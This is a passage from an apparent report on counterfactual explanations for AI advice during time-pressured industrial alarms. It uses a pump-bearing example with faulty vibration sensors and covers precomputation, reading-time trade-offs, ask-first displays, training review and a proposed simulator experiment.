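| Use it in training and review | All the time it would take during an alarm | No help with the present alarm | Controllers' opinions, and untimed learning experiments |

Computing in advance is straightforward, but the stored answer needs a check. Suppose that ten minutes before the alarm, the bearing was at 82 °C, and the software computed that the model would let the pump run at 5.6 mm/s or less. At 84 °C this is no longer true, because the score at 5.6 mm/s is 0.2. The software can detect this by running the model once on the stored answer, and then start a new search from that answer.

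This saves only computing time, while the sensor check takes 60 of the 90 seconds. Moving the check earlier too would be more useful. If the vibration sensor shows 5.4 mm/s at 82 °C, the score is −0.1, and the software could warn that the model will advise a shutdown above 5.6 mm/s. The operator would then have a reason to check the sensor before any alarm, and would find that it reads 2 mm/s too high. One controller interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues suggested something similar, with explanations available at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Too many early warnings would create a new burden, so the plant would have to limit them to pumps close to the boundary.

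Showing a single counterfactual saves reading time but lets the software choose the sensor. If each counterfactual takes 10 seconds to read, reading two would leave 10 seconds for computing and acting, and reading three would leave none. A second counterfactual may be worth the time if the operator knows something the software doesn't, for example that a fitter replaced the vibration sensor this morning. An operator who knows nothing about either sensor would gain little from it and might lose time choosing. A short line for each sensor, with its last confirmed reading, might be a reasonable compromise.

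To show an explanation only when people disagree with the AI, the software could ask for their decision before displaying its advice. Asking first also reduced overreliance in the timed experiment of Swaroop and colleagues, but people took 14 seconds longer, and the operator has only 20 to spare. Also, an operator who sees a false reading of 7 mm/s will probably agree with the model that the pump should stop, so the display would hide the counterfactual when it could lead them to the fault. A "Why?" button has the same weakness, because people who agree with the advice are unlikely to press it. Swaroop and colleagues left testing on-request advice under time pressure to later work.

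If a standby pump can take over at once, the operator can avoid the deadline by accepting the shutdown and checking both sensors afterwards. The counterfactual is still useful for finding the fault, but it no longer matters which sensor comes first. This doesn't work when the decision is hard to undo or when stopping is dangerous.

Training and review also take place without a deadline. Controllers in the studies by Hurter and colleagues and by Fennedy and colleagues thought detailed explanations would be more useful in those settings than during live work. Buçinca and colleagues found that people learned from explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would likely make, but those explanations were not counterfactuals, and the learning test had no time limit. At the plant, staff could review every counterfactual from the previous day's alarms the next morning and check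 all the sensors involved. The results would also improve the records of how often each sensor is wrong, which the software needs to rank counterfactuals during the next alarm.

A training simulator would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Operators would get 90 seconds per alarm. Some alarms would come from a planted sensor fault and others from a failing pump. Half the operators would see only the AI's advice, and half would also see a counterfactual. Researchers could count how often each group found the sensor fault and how often it kept a failing pump running.
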